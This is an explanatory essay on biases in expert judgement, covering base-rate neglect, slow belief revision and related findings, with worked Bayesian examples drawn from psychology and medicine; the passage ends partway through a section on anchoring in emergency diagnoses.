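# Judgement biases among expert scientists: jumping to conclusions, slow belief revision and sensitivity to the latest news

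## What counts as a bias in an expert's judgement

A judgement bias is a systematic error in how a person forms or revises beliefs. Three such biases bear directly on scientific work. The first is jumping to a conclusion from little evidence, as when a biologist gives a drug to three mice, sees the tumours shrink in two, and tells colleagues that it works. The second is revising a settled belief too slowly, as when a physicist who has trusted a theory for twenty years reads a careful experiment that contradicts it and moves from 95% confidence to 94%. The third is giving too much weight to the latest news, as when an epidemiologist doubles her winter forecast after one bad week in October, then halves it after a mild one.

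In everyday speech a biased person is an unfair one, but researchers use the word more broadly. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, found researchers applying it to systematic error, to any error, and sometimes to perfectly rational habits. The economist Daniel Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, defines a bias more narrowly as a departure from correct reasoning about probabilities. This definition needs a standard of correct reasoning, which is usually Bayes' rule.

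### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

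Suppose a geneticist thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain gene affects a disease. She runs a type of study that comes out positive 80% of the time when a gene affects the disease and 20% of the time when it does not, and she gets a positive result. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, and the prior odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9. Her posterior odds should therefore be 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Her confidence should roughly triple, but she should still think the gene probably does not affect the disease.

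### Two research traditions

In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards and his students began to measure people's opinions against this rule. In one of his illustrations, which Benjamin reproduces, one urn holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the right answer is 97%. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and each blue chip 3/7, so the four blues cancel four of the reds, and the remaining four reds give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, in favour of the mostly red urn.

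Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, called this pattern conservatism, meaning that people revise their beliefs in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, described human beings in general as "conservative processors of fallible information".

Daniel Kahneman first heard of this work in 1968 from his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky. It struck him as odd because it did not fit what he later called "the everyday observation of people commonly jumping to conclusions". The two went on to found the research programme called heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes misleads. One is representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Another is availability,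 which means judging probability by how easily examples come to mind.

Kahneman and Tversky's best evidence for jumping to conclusions came from a 1973 experiment. They described a man called Jack as a careful family man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked people for the probability that he was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the description came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. However strongly the description suggests an engineer, the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so Bayes' rule requires their odds to differ by the same factor as the prior odds, about 5.4. Averaged over Jack and four similar sketches, the groups' answers were 50% and 55% respectively. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) calculate in *Base-Rate Neglect* that the odds differed by a factor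 of only 1.2. This error is called base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something was before the new evidence came in.

Many psychologists concluded that the newer findings had overturned the older ones, and by the early 1980s they had largely abandoned the urn experiments. Benjamin thinks the two sets of findings never conflicted, and an equation from economics shows why.

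### Grether's equation

The economist David Grether tested Kahneman and Tversky's ideas in 1980, drawing balls from urns in front of his participants. The model behind his analysis gives Bayes' rule two adjustable weights:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so researchers can estimate c and d from people's answers by ordinary regression. A Bayesian has c = d = 1. Someone with c below 1 underuses the evidence, and someone with d below 1 neglects the base rate.

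If the geneticist has d = 0 and c = 1, she ignores how unlikely her claim was before the study. Her posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, 4 to 1, and she reports 80%. If she has d = 1 and c = 0.5, she gives the prior its full weight but treats the study as weaker evidence than it is. Her odds are the square root of 4 times 1/9, or 2/9, and she reports about 18%. The correct answer is 31%, so 80% is an overreaction (she has moved further than Bayes' rule prescribes) and 18% is an underreaction. If c and d are both 0.5, the two errors do not cancel. Her odds are the square root of 4/9, or 2/3, and she reports 40%, which is too confident even though she has underused her evidence.

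Experimenters can isolate each weight. When the prior is 50%, the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so d drops out and any error must come from c. Edwards's urn problem uses a 50% prior, and laboratory averages of c are well below 1. When the evidence is worthless, the likelihood ratio is 1, so c drops out and any error must come from d.

In the original test, *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, Grether (1980) confirmed that participants neglected base rates if they were inexperienced or had no money at stake. His evidence was less clear for experienced participants with money at stake, which is a reason for caution in applying results from novices to experts. Benjamin also treats c and d as a summary of how people behave on a given task, and does not claim that either is a fixed trait of a person. A physicist who gives too little weight to evidence from draws of poker chips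 may therefore weigh evidence from particle tracks more accurately.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

An experimenter who fills an urn knows the likelihood ratio, but nobody knows it for a fossil or a clinical trial, and experts can honestly disagree about how strong such evidence is. One way around this problem is to compare the experts' judgements with what happens later.

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the things she gives a 70% chance happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose an oncologist gives each of ten patients a 70% chance of responding to a treatment, and seven respond. Her calibration is perfect. Her squared difference is 0.09 for each patient who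 responded and 0.49 for each who did not, which averages 0.21. A colleague who said 90% for every patient would score 0.25, and one who said 100% would score 0.30. A doctor who could tell the patients apart, and gave 90% to the seven who responded and 20% to the three who did not, would score 0.019.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score for forecasts of rain. In a worked example in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), it rained on three occasions out of ten and the forecaster scored 0.095. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he counted the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately.) A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.21, because those forecasts, though perfectly calibrated, would not have distinguished wet occasions from dry ones. Brier also compared 85 forecasts with the weather that followed.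 When forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

### Why a Bayesian cannot predict her own next revision

When a question takes decades to resolve, we can use a weaker check that needs only a record of what a person believed and when. A Bayesian's present belief equals the average of the beliefs she might hold next, weighted by their probability. If she expected to be more confident next month, she would already have reason to be more confident today.

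Before her study, the geneticist can work out how each result would change her belief. A positive result has an overall probability of 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and a negative one 74%.

| How she updates | After a positive result | After a negative result | Average before the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule (c = 1, d = 1) | 31% | 3% | 10% |
| Ignoring the base rate (c = 1, d = 0) | 80% | 20% | 36% |
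| Underusing the evidence (c = 0.5, d = 1) | 18% | 5% | 9% |

If an expert ignores the base rate, her belief will rise from 10% whatever the study finds, so a colleague who knew her habits could bet on the rise before seeing the result.

The rule applies to the average revision. A Bayesian geneticist can know that a small fall in belief is more likely than a rise, as long as the rise would be large enough to balance it. So a run of revisions in the same direction need not be a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the example of a politician who wins an election only by avoiding gaffes until polling day. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe in each, a Bayesian observer puts the chance of a win at 12.5% and, if the weeks pass without a gaffe, correctly raises it to 25%, 50% and then 100%. In seven cases out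 of eight, a gaffe occurs and the belief drops to zero.

Frequent big jumps suggest a bias, because a Bayesian's belief should go from 5% to 100% at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin use the same principle to build a statistical test for excess movement in beliefs, which can add up many smaller changes.

### Noise, priors and incentives

Random error can make forecasts as inaccurate as bias can. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, define bias as predictable error and noise as unpredictable error. They illustrate the difference with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Without further information, the answer is 25%. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% in every round, which is bias. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of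 the two, and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her answers average 25%, so she has no bias, but over many rounds her Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25, against 0.20 for the biased forecaster.

Someone who heard the real first toss would also say 50% or 0%, and would score 0.125. Comparing forecasts with outcomes over many rounds is the only way to distinguish her knowledge from the other forecaster's noise. Satopää and colleagues consider it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate bias from noise for a single event.

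A little bias can even make estimates more accurate, because average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Hahn and Harris give the example of estimating how common a disease is from a small sample. If none of five people has it, the unbiased estimate is zero. A statistician who starts from a prior that treats every rate as equally likely will estimate 1/7, about 14%. Her method biases estimates towards 50%, but over the range of possible true rates, its estimates are closer on average.

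Random error can also look like bias. Suppose people's private opinions are exactly right, but their reports vary randomly around those opinions. When the right answer is 97%, a report can be at most three points too high but many more too low, so the average report looks conservative. If we instead group the reports by what people said, those who said 97% will include many who believed something lower but erred upwards, so as a group they look overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error to reconcile two seemingly contradictory literatures. It probably explains only part of the conservatism in the urn studies, and according to Hahn and Harris, the causes of that conservatism are not fully resolved.

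Two experts can also end up far apart without either making a mistake. A colleague who initially gave the geneticist's claim a 50% probability should move to 80% after the positive study. The geneticist also reports 80% if she ignores her 10% prior. The final figure alone therefore doesn't show whether an expert reasoned well, so a test for bias has to record the prior or, as Kahneman and Tversky did, supply it. Experts may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. In the urn studies, people's revisions fitted their own estimates of the strength of the evidence better than they fitted the true values, which suggests that some of them misjudged how much the chips they saw should count as evidence but reasoned fairly well from that estimate.

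Experts also do not always say what they believe. Brier worried about forecasters who focused more on the scoring system than on the weather and resorted to "hedging". His score removes the incentive to hedge, because a person who believes 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%. In the oncologist's case, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and saying 90% or 100% gives a worse one. But this works only for people who care about the score, and a scientist with a pending grant application may care more about getting the grant.

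Actions are an even less reliable guide to belief. A radiologist who considers a missed cancer twenty times as bad as a needless follow-up should refer every patient whose probability of cancer exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. She will raise many false alarms, but these do not show that she overestimates the risk.

### What one wrong forecast can show

A calibrated expert's 90% forecasts are wrong 10% of the time. If an overconfident expert's 90% forecasts are wrong 30% of the time, a single miss is evidence of overconfidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. This is weaker than the evidence from the geneticist's study, and calling an expert biased because of one miss would itself be jumping to a conclusion. Six misses in twenty such forecasts would be stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 22.

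A single outcome can be strong evidence against a very extreme forecast. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on the twenty-fifth shuttle mission. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA's official estimate until then was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. By that estimate, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 launches was 1 in 4,000. At a risk of 1 in 100 per launch, it would have been 22%, so the accident favours the higher risk by a factor of almost 900. The official estimate was surely wrong, but we can't tell from the accident whether the people who issued it believed it.

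Plous also quotes a Ukrainian minister who, two months before the Chernobyl accident, put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. The remark is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. People remember it because of the accident, and nobody collects the similar assurances that officials gave about plants that kept running safely.

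## Jumping to conclusions from little evidence

The biologist who gave a drug to three mice and saw two tumours shrink has some evidence that it works. Suppose that an effective drug shrinks 70% of tumours of this kind, and that 30% shrink without treatment. The chance that two out of three shrink is then 44% if the drug works and 19% if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If one candidate drug in twenty works, her probability that this one works should rise from 5% to about 11%.

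Instead she tells her colleagues that the drug works. Two shrunken tumours look like what an effective drug would produce. She thinks of a mechanism (the drug cuts off the tumour's blood supply) and a reason for the exception (the third mouse was sickly), and now all three results fit one story. The story would be no more coherent if it were based on three hundred mice, and it doesn't include the fact that nineteen in twenty drugs fail, so she overlooks both the sample size and the base rate. Once she has an explanation, she also stops looking for evidence and never checks how many tumours shrink in untreated mice.

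Kahneman argued in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that people's confidence depends much more on how coherent their story is than on how much evidence they have for it. Researchers have mostly studied the steps of this error separately, starting with sample size.

### The law of small numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1971) gave a questionnaire to psychologists at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association for *Belief in the law of small numbers*. In one question, they asked the psychologists to imagine testing 20 people and getting a statistically significant result, meaning one that would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The psychologists then had to estimate the probability that 10 more people would give a significant result on their own.

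The median answer was 85%. The right answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents said anything between 40% and 60%.

The imaginary result had a z-score of 2.23, which means that it lay 2.23 standard errors from zero. If the true effect equals the one observed in the first group, a new group half the size has an expected z-score of 2.23/√2, or 1.58. This is just below the 1.645 needed for significance on the one-tailed test in the question, so the probability of a significant result is 47%. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior gets 48%, and one who starts out doubting the effect would get a lower probability.

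The law of large numbers guarantees that very large samples resemble the population they come from. Tversky and Kahneman joked that their colleagues also believed in a law of small numbers. They attribute this belief to representativeness, because people expect even a small sample to closely resemble its population. If four of the first five infants in a study prefer the same toy, many psychologists will feel fairly sure that infants in general prefer it. Yet if infants had no preference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur three times in eight.

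People also expect later results in a sample to offset early extreme ones. Suppose the average IQ in a city is 100, and the first of 50 randomly chosen children scores 150. The expected average for the 50 is 101, because the other 49 should average 100. Many people say 100, as if the later children would score below average to make up for the first.

The same faith made the psychologists judge replications harshly. In another question, a doctoral student finds a surprising effect in 40 animals, then repeats the experiment on 20 more. The second effect is in the same direction but only two-thirds the size, and it misses significance. Chance could easily explain the difference, yet 30 of the 77 people who answered advised the student to look for an explanation. Tversky and Kahneman call this "explaining noise". A scientist who finds a cause for every discrepancy never learns how much samples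 vary, which also protects the belief.

These respondents had statistical training, and those at the mathematical psychology meeting did no better than the rest. But the study is thin by modern standards, and Peer Community In, a service that reviews research plans, calls it "shockingly sparse on details" in its recommendation of a planned replication by Hong and Feldman. The evidence for the underlying misconception is stronger. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid people for accuracy and still found that they overestimated how often short runs of coin flips are balanced between heads and tails.

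### How often a true effect fails to replicate

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real effect. Tversky and Kahneman describe a psychologist who expects a correlation of 0.35 between two traits, looks up the sample size at which 0.35 becomes significant, finds 33, and tests 33 people. Even if he has guessed the true correlation exactly, the correlation in his sample is about as likely to fall below 0.35 as above it, so his study has a power of 50%.

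Many studies are too small to detect a real effect reliably. Suppose a teaching method truly raises test scores by half a standard deviation, which the statistician Jacob Cohen classed as a medium effect. A researcher compares 20 pupils who learn by the new method with 20 who don't. The standard error of the difference is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32 standard deviations, so she can expect a z-score of 0.5/0.32, or about 1.6. The usual two-tailed test requires 1.96, so she has about a 35% chance of a significant result. To raise that chance to 80%, she would need 64 pupils in each group.

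A failure in the small study should therefore hardly change her belief. It happens 65% of the time if the method works and 97.5% of the time if it doesn't (the other 2.5% are flukes in the predicted direction). The likelihood ratio is 2/3, which lowers a belief of 50% to 40%. A scientist who expects true effects to show up nearly every time would treat the same failure as close to a refutation.

Cohen's 1962 review of a volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology* found an average statistical power of 48% for medium effects and 18% for small ones. Tversky and Kahneman point out that significance tests gave journals some protection against hasty claims by researchers who trusted small samples. But there was no comparable safeguard against studies too small to confirm a true hypothesis.

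### The Harvard question

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave a problem to faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of people without the disease test positive. Somebody tests positive, and you know nothing about their symptoms. What is the chance that they have the disease?

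If the test detects every case, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 100/5, or 20. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 20 to 999, and the chance of disease is about 2%. According to Cosmides and Tooby (1996), only 18% of the respondents gave this answer, and 45% said 95%.

The question didn't specify how many cases the test detects, but this doesn't justify an answer of 95%, because if the test missed some cases, the right answer would be even lower than 2%. Cosmides and Tooby point out that other answers are defensible if the respondent doubts that the patient was drawn at random from the population. Doctors do mostly test people they already suspect are ill. But to reach 95%, a respondent would have to assume that about half the people tested had a disease that affects one in a thousand.

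In 2014, Manrai and colleagues repeated the question with a group of 61 doctors, other hospital staff and medical students. Fourteen got it right, including 6 of the 25 attending physicians and 2 of the 10 students (Science News, *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*). The most common answer was 95%, given by 27 people (quoted in Greenspun, 2015, *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*), almost the same share as in 1978. The share of right answers rose from 18% to 23%, but with so few respondents that could easily be chance.

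In a larger survey, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) supplied the information missing from the question by telling 553 primary-care practitioners that the test detected every case. The median answer was still 95%.

Somebody who ignores the base rate will say 95%, because odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of 95%. But so will somebody who thinks that a "false positive rate" of 5% means that 5% of positive results are wrong. This misunderstanding of the term was common at the time. *When doctors meet numbers*, a 1981 survey of 281 doctors and medical students, found that they often disagreed about what it meant.

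Jargon can't be the whole explanation, because people make a similar error without it. In a problem that Kahneman and Tversky devised, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The chance that it was green is 41%. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave people this problem, 36% of them said 80%, which was the most common answer, and only 10% came close to 41%.

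Representativeness doesn't explain these answers well either. A description of a careful man who likes puzzles resembles an engineer, but a positive test is just a number, with no such resemblance to judge. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accepted that the heuristic could not account for the Harvard results. Bar-Hillel proposed that people consider the base rate less relevant than evidence about the particular case.

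### When supportive evidence weakens a belief

In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin and colleagues model a person who reads new evidence correctly but underweights what she believed before it arrived:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × (prior odds)^α

This is Grether's equation without the logarithms, with full weight on the evidence and α as the weight on the prior. Benjamin's pooled estimate of α is about 0.6 across 14 papers of urn-type experiments, and about 0.4 across the six that paid people for accuracy. So most people neglect the prior only in part, but even partial neglect causes a large error when the disease is rare. At α = 0.6, prior odds of 1 to 999 count as only 1 to 63, and the answer to the Harvard question becomes 24%.

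More strangely, the model implies that good news can make someone more worried. Suppose a disease affects 5% of the people who take a test, and the test is right 90% of the time whether or not they have it. A woman who knows this is 95% sure that she is healthy before she tests negative. By Bayes' rule, she should then be more than 99% sure. If she ignores the base rate, her confidence instead falls to 90%.

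This can happen with partial neglect too. A physicist who is 90% confident in a theory and has α = 0.5 starts with prior odds of 9 to 1, which shrink to 3 to 1 as soon as any new evidence arrives. If the evidence favours the theory by a factor of 2, she ends up at 6 to 1, or 86%, when she should have risen to 95%. Any supportive result with a likelihood ratio below 3 will lower her confidence.

Benjamin and colleagues find signs of this in older experiments. Griffin and Tversky (1992) told people that a coin had a 90% chance of favouring heads (landing heads 60% of the time) and a 10% chance of favouring tails to the same degree. Six heads in ten spins should have raised their confidence that it favoured heads from 90% to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Underusing the evidence could explain a smaller rise, but not a fall. The support is thin, though, because Griffin and Tversky did not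 draw attention to the pattern, and the only other example comes from a problem of Bar-Hillel's for which she reported just the most common answer.

The woman's negative test also shows why "jumping to conclusions" describes only half of base-rate neglect. If she had tested positive, she would have gone from 5% to 90%, when the right answer was 32%. But 86% of people who take this test get a negative result, and neglecting the base rate makes them less sure than they should be. Textbook problems show only the overconfident case because they pair a positive result with a rare disease.

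### The same problem in natural frequencies

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage replied in 1995 that these experiments had presented the information in a form that people's minds handle badly. They compared the mind to a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which would fail on Roman ones even though it could do the arithmetic. People learn about the world by meeting cases one at a time, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed giving them natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within a single population. Here is the Harvard question in both forms:

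| | In percentages | In natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% of people have the disease | 1 person in 1,000 has the disease |
| People with the disease | 100% test positive | That 1 person tests positive |
| People without the disease | 5% test positive | About 50 of the other 999 test positive |
| Question | What is the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease? | How many of the people who test positive have the disease? |
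| Calculation | (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) | 1 / (1 + 50) |

Both calculations give 2%, but the counts already include the base rate, so people who use them don't need to account for it separately.

Cosmides and Tooby gave the original wording to 25 Stanford students, of whom 12% answered correctly and 56% said 95%. Among students who received counts, the right answer was the most common. The wording with counts also defined a false positive and stated how many cases the test detects, but in further experiments these clarifications helped much less without the counts.

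Doctors also do better with natural frequencies. For *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave four diagnostic problems to 48 German physicians, who got 10% right when the information was in probabilities and 46% right when it was in natural frequencies. The corresponding figures were 7% and 45% for medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, and 20% and 39% for managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*.

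More than half the answers in each of these groups were still wrong, and the error rate is higher across the whole literature. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which the average success rate rose from 4% to 24%. *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* reports three studies in which only 14% to 17% of participants succeeded, even with natural frequencies. Schooling may be one reason. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked people to write down their working and found that many had converted the counts back into probabilities and then failed to solve the problem.

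Psychologists also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and his supporters think counts match the way people naturally gather information. Others think counts just make it easy to see that sick people are a small share of those who test positive, and that a good diagram would help just as much. Either way, the improvement suggests that many people who get the percentage version wrong are willing to use a base rate but can't see how it fits into the calculation.

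This is of limited help to working scientists. Clinical information usually comes in percentages, so Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) used them in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*. On their hardest problem, about Covid tests, 28 of 30 hospital doctors were wrong. Counts also require a set of similar cases. A doctor can imagine a thousand patients, but a physicist judging a surprising claim about a new particle first has to decide which earlier claims to count. And the reply concerns base rates, so it gives no reason to think that the psychologists of 1971 were right about small samples.

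### First impressions and premature closure

In real clinics, doctors aren't told the base rate, so Morgan and colleagues also described patients and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test. One patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness and faint breath sounds on one side. The median estimate of the probability that she had pneumonia was 80%, but the research evidence supports 25% to 42%. After a clear chest X-ray, the median fell to 50%, still far above the correct 10% to 19%.

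The practitioners lowered their estimates slightly more than the clear X-ray warranted. A clear X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 1/3, which should take someone from 80% to 57%. Their mistake was overestimating the probability of pneumonia before the X-ray. The patient sounds like a textbook case, and judging by resemblance would produce this kind of overestimate, although the survey could not establish the cause.

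The results for mammograms were similar. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk, practitioners' median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5% before the test and 50% after a positive result. The evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3% before and 3% to 9% after. The size of the update was reasonable, though, because a doctor who started at 5% should have moved to between 41% and 63%. With exercise tests of the heart, practitioners gave a positive result far too much weight. Their estimate rose from 10% to 70%, when it should have risen only to about 20%.

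A confident first impression does more harm if it ends the search for other explanations. Doctors call it premature closure when one of them settles on a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Mark Graber and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a patient's death. They found faults in the doctors' thinking in 74 cases, and premature closure was the most common fault.

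The base-rate neglect model may explain one way that a short list of alternatives contributes to this error. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and heart failure equally well, and the doctor ignores how common each one is. If she asks herself "pneumonia or something else?", she will give pneumonia 50%. If she divides "something else" into the clot and heart failure, she will give pneumonia 33%. A Bayesian would give pneumonia the same probability however she divided up the possibilities.

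Graber's figures can't show how often settling on a diagnosis early leads to a mistake, because the team studied only errors. Reviewers who know the right diagnosis can also easily see what the doctor should have checked next. Doctors have to stop investigating at some point to treat patients, and in many cases they stop early with the correct diagnosis. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to follow both correct and incorrect quick diagnoses.

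### "Jumping to conclusions" as a clinical term

Psychiatric researchers use "jumping to conclusions" in a narrower sense, which they measure with the beads task. One jar holds 85 beads of one colour and 15 of another, and a second jar holds the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one jar, and the participant says when she has seen enough to tell which jar it is. Researchers commonly count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to a conclusion, and people with delusions decide this early more often than healthy volunteers.

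The beads task measures how much evidence a person asks for, whereas the Harvard question measures what people infer from evidence they already have. People who stop early in the beads task may not be misjudging the probability. Two beads of the same colour make one jar 97% likely, so a participant with nothing at stake might reasonably stop there.

The patient findings also come from comparing people with a mental illness to people without one. Patients may stop early because of their symptoms, their medication or the effort of concentrating, and these are unlikely reasons for a healthy biologist to trust a result from three mice. Her haste does not suggest that she is prone to delusions, and we cannot use the number of beads patients ask for to predict how many mice she will consider enough.

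## Revising beliefs too slowly

When the physicist reads a careful experiment against her theory and lowers her confidence in it from 95% to 94%, her odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 16 to 1. This would be correct if the experiment had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, making it weaker evidence than one poker chip from Edwards's urns. The experiment probably deserves more weight than that, but the size of such an error is easier to measure with poker chips.

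### Twenty chips from a bag

*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report for the US Air Force, includes an early experiment that Edwards wrote up with Phillips. Five undergraduates at the University of Michigan saw ten bags, each holding 100 poker chips. Some bags held 70 red chips and 30 blue, and the rest held 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter told the students how many bags of each type there were, chose one bag, and drew 20 chips from it, putting each back before drawing the next. After every draw, the students gave their probabilities that the bag was mostly red and that it was mostly blue. They did this for 24 sequences of chips, some of which used bags with a 60 to 40 split instead.

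Suppose five of the bags are mostly red, so that the prior odds are even, and the 20 chips are 15 red and 5 blue. The ten surplus reds give odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, that the bag is mostly red. When Bayes' rule gave a probability above 99.9%, the students said between 80% and 90%, although two red chips on their own would justify 84%.

The students' errors were very regular. One student gave the answers that Bayes' rule would give for bags split somewhere between 51–49 and 55–45. Edwards had seen the same conservatism in an earlier task based on a radar display, where people weighed four hypotheses using 48 stated probabilities, and he had blamed the difficulty of the task. He and Phillips chose the bags because they could think of nothing simpler, and the students were still conservative, though somewhat less so.

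Five students is a very small sample, but many larger experiments have given similar results. Benjamin pooled 16 papers on problems of this kind and estimated the average weight on the evidence, the c in Grether's equation, at 0.20. In experiments that paid for accuracy it was 0.38. Edwards's eight red and four blue chips have a likelihood ratio of 30, so the correct answer is 97%. A person with c = 0.20 treats the ratio as 2 and answers 66%, while a person with c = 0.38 answers 78%.

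People do better when they revise their beliefs after each new piece of evidence. Benjamin's average for studies of this type is 0.53. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from people who don't revise their beliefs at all. In several of the studies, between a third and a half of participants left their answer unchanged after a given signal.

Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism shrank as each chip became less informative. When the evidence was almost uninformative, Edwards's students even revised their beliefs too much. So the experiments show that people revise their beliefs much too little when the evidence is strong, but not that they underreact to all evidence.

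### Misreading, combining and avoiding extremes

One explanation is that people misjudge how likely each urn is to produce a given sample. A mostly blue urn produces exactly eight reds in twelve draws less than 1% of the time, and a mostly red urn does so 23% of the time. Someone who gets the second figure right but thinks the first is 6% should conclude that the urn is mostly red with 79% probability, which is close to what most people say. People do tend to overestimate how often such unlikely samples occur. But this can't easily explain why they also revise too little after a single chip. Someone who knows an urn is 70% red is unlikely to misjudge the chance of drawing one red chip, yet Benjamin's average c for a single draw is 0.70.

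Edwards preferred the explanation that people interpret each item well enough but fail to combine the items correctly. In one study he cites, people supplied their own likelihoods and were still conservative when they combined them. He thought this mattered for the Air Force. Modern command systems gathered information by very advanced means, he wrote, and then processed it as Alexander the Great had, by showing it to the commander and letting him decide. Edwards proposed that experts should judge the strength of each report and leave the multiplication to a computer.

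Benjamin points out a weakness in the evidence for this explanation. If people are unsure of the likelihoods they supply, or report them with error, Bayes' rule applied to those figures isn't the right standard for judging their conclusions.

Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, argued for a third possibility, that people avoid giving extreme answers. In his experiments, people's odds matched the Bayesian odds almost exactly when the correct odds were moderate, but were not extreme enough when the correct odds were extreme. On this account, people may have reached the right conclusion but been reluctant to give an answer like "99.9%".

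Edwards had tested a version of this idea with fifteen more students. Some reported probabilities by distributing 100 washers over two pegs. Others stated odds aloud or moved a pointer along a scale of odds. Odds have no upper limit, so these students could always go higher. Using odds helped only a little. The students with washers behaved as if the 70–30 bags were 55–45, and the others as if they were 56–44 or 57–43.

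Griffin and Tversky provide a cleaner test, using a coin that lands on its favoured side 60% of the time. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen are equally strong evidence that the coin favours heads, because heads lead by three in both cases. The correct probability is 77% each time. People were less confident after seventeen spins, which a dislike of extreme answers alone can't explain, because it would affect both answers equally. Benjamin concludes that all three explanations have some support and that nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

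The students may also have doubted the experimenter, and they would have been right to. In the experiment with the washers, he prepared the sequences in advance, threw out any that looked unrepresentative, and then only pretended to draw the chips from a bag.

### Anchoring on the reason for a visit

Before a doctor sees a patient in an emergency department, the triage staff have usually written a note with their first impression of the patient. Psychologists call it anchoring if the doctor stays too close to that impression as she learns more. Even an irrelevant starting point can act as an anchor. In laboratory studies, random numbers shift people's estimates because people adjust away from the number and stop too soon.

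UCLA Health's *Anchoring bias can delay testing and diagnosis* describes a study in which Ly and colleagues (2023) looked for anchoring in the records of 108,000 patients with congestive heart failure. All the patients had come to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments with shortness of breath between 2011 and 2018. Heart failure can cause this symptom, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. The recorded reason for the visit mentioned heart failure for some patients and something broader, such as "shortness of breath", for others.

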